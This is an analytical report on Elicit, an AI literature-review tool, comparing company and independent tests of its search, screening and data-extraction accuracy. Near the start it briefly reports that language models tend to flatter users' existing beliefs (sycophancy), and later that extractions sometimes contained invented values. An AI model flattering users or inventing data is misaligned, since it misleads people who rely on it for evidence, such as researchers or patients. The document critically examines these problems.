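A KQED host asked Byun whether Elicit had some responsibility towards people doing their own medical research, such as someone deciding which peptide to inject. She answered that language models tend to praise whatever users think, a tendency known as sycophancy, and that Elicit tries to avoid this. She said Elicit runs specific tests of how easy a model is to push around, but she gave no results.

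A model can resist all such pressure and still produce one-sided research if the user asks a one-sided question. In her 2024 webinar, Byun showed how to avoid this by searching separately for the positive and negative effects of screen time on children, then combining papers from both searches in one table. But a user who doesn't think to run both searches could get a table of real, accurately cited papers that all support the same side.

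James Brady, the head of engineering, wrote Ought's 2022 reply about confirmation bias. He said that when a user opened a paper's details, Elicit looked for papers with different conclusions and showed them, so that users wouldn't end up with one-sided evidence by accident. He added that professional researchers were relatively immune to this mistake because they care a lot about careful reasoning. Elicit also did not rank papers higher for being widely cited, so that less famous authors had a chance.

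The feature is a sensible response, but it looked for criticism only in papers that cited a study, so it would have missed contrary results in papers that didn't. The claim about researchers is much weaker. Brady offered no evidence for it, and Ought advised its users, most of them researchers, to search for both sides of a question to reduce confirmation bias.

Brady expected Elicit to be no more useful in the long run than other search tools built on language models to people who want support for a belief they already hold. That may be true, but it would only mean that Elicit does no more harm than its competitors. Accurate citations also make a selective argument harder to fault, because a reader who checks them will find that each one supports its claim. The reader would have to be willing to search for other evidence to discover what the argument left out.

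### Who will do the checking

Byun told The Cognitive Revolution that she believes generation will be more or less solved in the next few years, so she expects people to move into evaluation. She thinks they first need to document how AI systems fail, collect good examples and make better verifiers. Often they cannot yet explain what good work looks like.

Ought worked on this problem before language models were good enough for it to arise. In experiments in 2018 and 2019, one person read a whole text and played a superhuman AI, while another, who had seen less of the text, had to evaluate that person's work. In 2024 Byun said the internet had been built to collect data and work from people and had not yet needed interfaces for evaluation. She wanted evaluation to become a "superpower" for Elicit.

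People may stop checking answers that are full of citations. Byun told KQED that if scientists feel they have to check everything, the tool doesn't save them much time. The time saved therefore depends on readers leaving many links unopened, and an unopened link can make a wrong claim look better supported than it is. Ought seems to have noticed a similar risk in 2022, when it renamed a column from "Answer to your question" to "Takeaway from abstract" because the old name sounded too strong.

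Some indirect evidence supports the worry. Almost all the researchers Silverchair interviewed find papers by looking at the title, the abstract, perhaps the figures, and the conclusion, and someone who read only those parts would miss the problem in the stroke trial. The AI company IntuitionLabs reports a 2025 survey of 2,430 researchers by the publisher Wiley, in which 84% used AI, up from 57% a year earlier. The share concerned about inaccuracy and hallucination rose from 51% to 64%. IntuitionLabs concludes that researchers have adopted AI faster than they have formed habits of checking it. But the survey figures measure use and concern, and worried researchers may well check more. A better test would be to plant errors in cited reports, record which links people open, and count the errors they catch.

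Evaluation also takes expertise, which people have mostly acquired by doing the work. In 2022, Ought asked which parts of research build expertise and which only waste time because the tools are bad, and it expected to wrestle with the question for a very long time. Byun's prediction makes the question more urgent, because a junior researcher who has never extracted data from a paper by hand may not know which extractions look wrong.

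Drug companies have a strong reason to check. Byun said auditors or regulators may ask them, months or years later, exactly how they reached a conclusion. Academics and individuals who use Elicit for a quick synthesis are much less likely to face such scrutiny.

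## How accurate Elicit is in company and independent tests

Elicit's error rate varies a lot between the stages of a review, and so does the amount of checking its users need to do. Elicit has published high accuracy figures for every stage. Independent researchers have mostly found somewhat lower figures for data extraction and, in early 2025, found a much lower one for finding papers.

### Sensitivity, specificity and precision

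Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of relevant studies that a search or screening step finds or keeps. Specificity is the share of irrelevant studies that screening rejects. Precision is the share of the studies found or kept that are relevant. Reviewers usually care most about sensitivity, because they can discard an irrelevant paper later but may never learn about a relevant one the software dropped.

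In May 2026 Elicit reported 97% sensitivity and 93% specificity for abstract screening. At those rates, if a search returned 5,000 abstracts, 50 of them relevant, Elicit would keep 48 or 49 of the relevant papers and about 347 of the 4,950 irrelevant ones. Reviewers would have far less to read, roughly 395 papers, but only 12% of them would be relevant.

Precision depends heavily on how common relevant papers are among those screened. In the test behind these rates, about 15% of the abstracts were relevant and precision was 70%. In the example, only 1% are relevant, so precision is far lower even though Elicit screens equally well.

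### Screening

In March 2025 Elicit announced that it "correctly screens in 94% of papers". That figure is only its sensitivity (93.6%). Its specificity was 62.8%, so in the example above it would have kept about 47 relevant papers and 1,841 irrelevant ones.

That test used 58 published reviews. A language model picked out papers that each review had included, which Elicit was supposed to keep. To find irrelevant papers, the company searched Consensus, another academic search engine, using each review's question, and removed any results that a language model rated as too relevant. This avoids counting relevant papers as irrelevant, but it also removes some of the hardest cases. About half of the wrong exclusions came from badly written screening criteria, which Elicit had generated. The company estimated that sensitivity would be about 96.4% if reviewers corrected the criteria first.

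The test behind the 2026 figures is better. Tang, Cappelleri and colleagues presented it at a conference that November in *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*. Four of them work at Pfizer and four at Elicit, and their results match those Elicit had published in May, so the paper doesn't independently confirm Elicit's figures. They reconstructed the searches of MEDLINE, a large medical database, used in 108 Cochrane reviews, and had Elicit classify 931 relevant and 5,162 irrelevant abstracts.

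They also tested full-text screening on 377 papers from 74 reviews and found a sensitivity of 99.5% and a specificity of 70%. These percentages imply that about 213 of the papers were relevant and that Elicit wrongly rejected one of them. This is a very good result, but with so few relevant papers, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 2.6%.

Elicit compares its abstract screening with that of two human reviewers working together, who it says reach 98% sensitivity and 69% specificity. The comparison is fair only if the humans screened similar papers, because papers that are obviously off topic are easier to reject. For the same reason, it is hard to tell how much of the rise in Elicit's own specificity, from 63% to 93%, came from better screening.

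### Finding the papers

Screening can only keep papers that the search has found. *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses* (Lau and Golder, 2025) tested both steps together on four recent reviews, two of which Golder had worked on. In February and March 2025, Lau and Golder gave Elicit one question per review. Elicit selected the 500 papers it rated most relevant, the limit at the time, and screened them against criteria that Lau and Golder had adjusted to match the original review. They then asked the original reviewers whether any extra papers Elicit had found should have been included.

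Elicit's sensitivity averaged 39.5%, ranging from 25.5% to 69.2%. The original searches averaged 94.5%, and the usual standard for a systematic review is at least 90%.

| Review | Papers in original review | Kept by Elicit | Screened out by Elicit | Never retrieved by Elicit | Extra eligible papers from Elicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms of vaping | 56 | 14 | 11 | 31 | 2 |
| Physical activity programmes | 50 | 12 | 11 | 27 | 1 |
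| Fertility treatment | 48 | 32 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Breast reconstruction | 41 | 12 | 8 | 21 | 4 |
| Total | 195 | 70 | 34 | 91 | 11 |

Elicit missed 125 of the 195 papers in the original reviews. Its search failed to retrieve 91 of them, and it screened out the other 34. A tool can therefore screen accurately and still have poor overall sensitivity. Because the search found only 104 of the papers (53%), even perfect screening could not have raised overall sensitivity above 53%.

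But screening also did much worse here than in Elicit's own test. It kept 70 of the 104 papers that reached it (67%), compared with the 94% that the company reported the same month. Elicit's stated reason for excluding a paper was often uncertainty, for example about the participants' exact ages or whether the study took place in the UK. A human reviewer would usually pass such a paper on to full-text screening.

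The 500-paper limit explains only some of the missing papers. The original searches for the physical activity and breast reconstruction reviews returned 4,868 and 6,308 records, well over that limit, but the searches on vaping and fertility returned only 381 and 347 and still found far more of the relevant papers than Elicit did. Of the 91 papers that Elicit never retrieved, 76 were in Semantic Scholar, the database it was searching, so the main problem was probably how it ranked papers.

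Elicit's precision averaged 41.8%, against 7.55% for the original searches, but Lau and Golder measured Elicit's precision after screening and the original searches' precision before it. Before screening, Elicit's 2,000 results contained at least 115 eligible papers, a precision of about 6%. Its search was therefore about as precise as the original ones, and its higher average came from the screening.

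The comparison also somewhat favours the original searches, because they supplied most of the list of relevant papers. Papers that both methods missed are not counted against either. Still, Elicit found 11 eligible papers that the original searches missed, including four fertility trials that were not in MEDLINE or Embase, the two main medical databases. Lau and Golder reasonably conclude that Elicit was a useful addition to a conventional search but could not replace one.

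Elicit could answer that it expected people to start with papers from other sources and add to them with its search. Anyone who used it that way would have missed much less. But the company advertised the product as a way to find papers in 80% less time "without compromising accuracy", and many users could have taken this to mean that Elicit's search was enough by itself.

### Whether the search has improved

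Tang and colleagues (2026) used the titles of 888 Cochrane reviews as queries and found that Elicit's search had 95% recall for the studies those reviews had included. If this holds up in ordinary use, Elicit has fixed most of the problem that Lau and Golder found. Multiplying this recall by the screening figures gives an overall sensitivity of about 92% (0.95 × 0.969 × 0.995), assuming the same rates apply when the steps run one after another.

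There are several reasons to expect a lower figure in practice:

- The test counted only studies with a DOI, a permanent identifier that obscure reports often lack.
- The reviews had between eight and nine such studies on average, while those in Lau and Golder's test had about 49 papers each. Finding everything is probably harder for a broad review.
- The abstract does not give the number of papers each search returned. Elicit now allows up to 40,000 papers in a review, and a search that returns thousands of results can reach high recall fairly easily.
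- The models may have seen some of these reviews in training. Lau and Golder chose very recent ones to avoid this.

Elicit's recall is much lower on BioASQ, a public test in which biomedical experts write questions and list papers sufficient to answer them. For example, they list two papers for the question of whether astronauts have a higher risk of cancer. Across 5,486 questions, Elicit found an average of 60.3% of the listed papers in its first 50 results and 70.8% in its first 200. The best of the five other academic search systems found 47.4% in its first 50. In August 2026, Prasad compared the same Elicit result with general web search tools in *Comparing Elicit to Web Search APIs*. Exa, the only one that returned enough results for a comparison at 50 papers, found 40.3%.

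These are company tests too, though Elicit has published the code and data needed to reproduce its own results. They are good evidence that Elicit searches biomedical papers better than the alternatives. They are weaker evidence about whether it finds every relevant paper, because the experts listed only enough papers to answer each question. A search can miss a listed paper and return an equally good one, which doesn't count toward its score.

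### Data extraction

In March 2025 Elicit claimed that its data extraction was 94–99% accurate. The lower figure came from comparing Elicit's answers with 128 carefully checked answers to standard questions, such as the number of participants. A language model judged whether the answers matched, and in an earlier test its judgments agreed with manual checks 89% of the time. The higher figure came from VDI/VDE, a German consulting firm that used Elicit for a review of educational interventions and found 1,502 of 1,511 extractions correct. In the 2026 test, Tang and colleagues found 95.6% accuracy on 319 extraction tasks from 28 Cochrane reviews.

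Independent results are more mixed. *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers* (Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues, 2025) compared Elicit's answers on seven items from each of 20 randomised trials with summaries that trained reviewers had written for a nursing database. Elicit gave more correct detail than the reviewers in 29.3% of cases and the same information in 20.7%. In 45.7% it was partly right but left out something important, and in 4.3% it gave different or wrong information. It did best on study design and worst on the effects of the treatment, where 19 of 20 answers were incomplete. That is a serious weakness, because reviewers need the effects to combine the studies' results.

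*Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* (Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, 2025) compared Elicit with ChatGPT on 30 articles from three reviews, with 90 extractions per tool. Elicit scored 92.2% on precision, recall and F1, which combines the two, while ChatGPT scored between 88.8% and 90.9%. The difference could easily be due to chance. Elicit was always correct on study design and participants, but only 77% of the time on the item specific to each review, compared with 80% for ChatGPT. Four of Elicit's answers and three of ChatGPT's contained confabulations, such as invented or wrongly labelled values.

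In this study, a general chatbot copied data out of papers about as well as Elicit did, which weakens Elicit's claim that general tools like ChatGPT are unusable for systematic reviews. But the company's argument is mostly about reproducible searches and documented exclusions, which the study did not test.

The largest of these comparisons, *Evaluating the AI Tool "Elicit" as a Semi-Automated Second Reviewer* (Hilkenmeier, Pelzer and colleagues, 2025), covers 602 data points from 43 studies of psychological factors in skin conditions. It scored Elicit and human reviewers against answers the research team had agreed on. Elicit got 81.4% right and the humans 86.7%. The difference was not statistically significant, but at about 32 values it is too large to treat the two as equal. Whenever Elicit and the human gave the same answer, it was correct.

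### Running the same extraction twice

Elicit applies the same procedure to every paper, but it can give different answers when someone repeats the procedure. Lagisz, Mizuno and colleagues tested this in *Using Elicit AI research assistant for data extraction in systematic reviews*, which covered seven reviews in the life and environmental sciences. For each review, they refined their instructions on eight papers, used them on eight new ones, and then repeated the extraction from a different user account.

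The two runs gave the same answer for 476 of 536 values, or almost 90%. Accuracy was also similar, at 86.6% and 85.6%. The supporting quotes matched much less often. The abstract gives the matching share as 46%, but this seems to be the wrong figure, because the counts in the paper show that 200 quotes matched (37%), 248 did not (46%), and the rest were missing from at least one run.

Reviewers rely on the quotes to check the values, so when the quotes differ, two people checking the same extraction may read different evidence. A different quote is not necessarily worse, since a paper may state its sample size in several places.

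Elicit then made its "high accuracy" mode the default, so the team ran all the extractions a third time in June 2025. Accuracy was 82.1%, slightly lower than before, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. Only 77% of the values matched the first run. A review team that reruns an extraction after an update therefore has to check it again.

Screening had similar problems. In the physical activity review, Elicit retrieved the same paper twice and treated the copies as different studies. According to Lau and Golder, it excluded one copy with a score of 4.1 and included the other with a score of 4.8. It also included nine studies from before 2015, although the criteria explicitly ruled them out.

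### Time saved

Elicit said in March 2025 that its product cut the time for systematic reviews by 80%, and that professional researchers were extracting data in 90% less time. It did not describe a test behind either number. The software probably saves a lot of time on screening because it can remove many abstracts, but the total savings depend on how much people check its work.

Better evidence comes from a similar use of Claude. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (2025) compares two methods of data extraction in six reviews that were already under way. In one group, Claude extracted the data and a person verified it, while in the other, people did all the work. The method with AI saved a median of 41 minutes per study, which would be about 34 hours for a review of 50 studies. Data were incorrect in 9.0% of cases with AI and 11.0% without it. This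 suggests that AI can still save time when a person checks its work, but it does not support time savings as high as 80% or 90% for Elicit.

### Why the figures differ

Much of the difference comes from what Elicit had to extract in each test. The company's 94% came from standard questions, on which independent researchers also found high accuracy. Most reviews also need information specific to their topic. Lagisz and colleagues tried 90 instructions for extracting such information. Within five rounds of refinement, 70 exceeded 87% accuracy, but only 48 of those stayed above that level on new papers. Users who test their instructions on a few papers can therefore expect somewhat worse results on the rest.

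Elicit's measured accuracy also depends on how answers are scored. In Bianchi and colleagues' data, it is 50% if an answer has to be complete, and about 96% if it only has to avoid being wrong. Helms Andersen and colleagues counted an answer as correct even if it left out one data point. Without that allowance, Elicit got 80 of 90 right, or 89%.

Elicit's main reply to critical tests is that the human answers may be wrong. The company strongly recommends that evaluators check who is right whenever the tool disagrees with a reviewer, and says that in its own testing the tool is often more accurate than humans. This is good advice, because a perfect tool will score only 95% against a human standard that is wrong 5% of the time. Hilkenmeier and colleagues also found that more than one in eight values extracted by humans were wrong.

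But human error does not explain most of the gap. Lagisz and colleagues checked the disagreements and found only eight errors in the human data, which they corrected before scoring Elicit. On a subset of 208 values, two human extractors disagreed 1.9% of the time, while Elicit differed from the correct answer 10.6% of the time. In Lau and Golder's test, Elicit found 11 papers that the original searches missed, but it missed 125 that they found.

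Who runs the test also matters. A company knows how to get the best results from its product and can choose which ones to publish, and the VDI/VDE figure comes from a customer case study. Independent researchers have less experience with the tool, but that is a weak excuse for lower accuracy in a product meant to be easy to use.

### Which results still apply

Most of the independent evidence predates the current product. Elicit began rebuilding its product in March or April 2025. Helms Andersen and colleagues ran their tests in mid-2024, as did Bianchi and colleagues, and Lau and Golder finished theirs on 11 March 2025. Elicit's own 94% figures are from the same month. Lagisz and colleagues' last run came after the change to high accuracy, but Elicit (2026) lists many later updates, including better keyword search in October 2025, larger systematic reviews in February 2026, and moving data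 extraction into the research agent that September. Hilkenmeier and colleagues published in December 2025, so they probably tested an older version too.

Results from later versions are encouraging but limited. *Effects of Low-Carbohydrate and Ketogenic Diets on Anaerobic Performance in Competitive Athletes* used Elicit in September and October 2025 to draft its data extractions, and found discrepancies with human reviewers in 3 of 15 studies, affecting about 0.9% of the fields. The review was small and was not designed to test Elicit, and people checking a draft may accept mistakes they would not have made themselves. Elicit also cites a randomised trial in which its hallucination rate was 1.0% across 5,100 data points, matching that of experienced reviewers. But a hallucination rate does not count omissions, which were by far the most common problem in Bianchi and colleagues' study.

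Cochrane is preparing a more useful test, which will compare AI tools with the usual human process inside real Cochrane reviews. Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues published the protocol, *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods*, in August 2026. They plan to measure accuracy, time, stability and the impact of errors in screening and extraction. They can also add or drop tools during the study, which should help because products have often changed by the time an evaluation appears.

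### Guidance for people writing reviews

Current guidance generally allows AI as long as people remain responsible for the results. The Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis (RAISE) framework calls for transparency and human oversight but has no legal force. Lau and Golder note that Cochrane's handbook and the PRISMA reporting guidelines also require a search that others can repeat, and argue that this requirement ruled out Elicit as the main search method in early 2025.

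Elicit has since responded to this objection. Its May 2026 version can run conventional keyword searches, which the company calls fully reproducible, and it records each search and the reason for each exclusion. Elicit still acknowledges that its AI-based search is less transparent and reproducible, and suggests using it as a supplement, which is close to what Lau and Golder recommended.

The rules may be looser for rapid reviews, which trade some thoroughness for speed. Swab, in the Journal of the Medical Library Association, cites guidance that software may be able to exclude records automatically in such reviews. For data extraction, the methods guide *From review to synthesis* suggests that one reviewer work with an AI tool while a second looks for discrepancies, and it says it is essential to verify the output.

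Helms Andersen, Hilkenmeier and Lagisz and their colleagues all recommend using Elicit as a second extractor alongside a person. This works well if the two make different mistakes, as they did in Hilkenmeier and colleagues' study. Given the error rates in that study, the person and Elicit must have disagreed on between 19% and 32% of the values, and someone would still have to go back to the papers to settle each disagreement.
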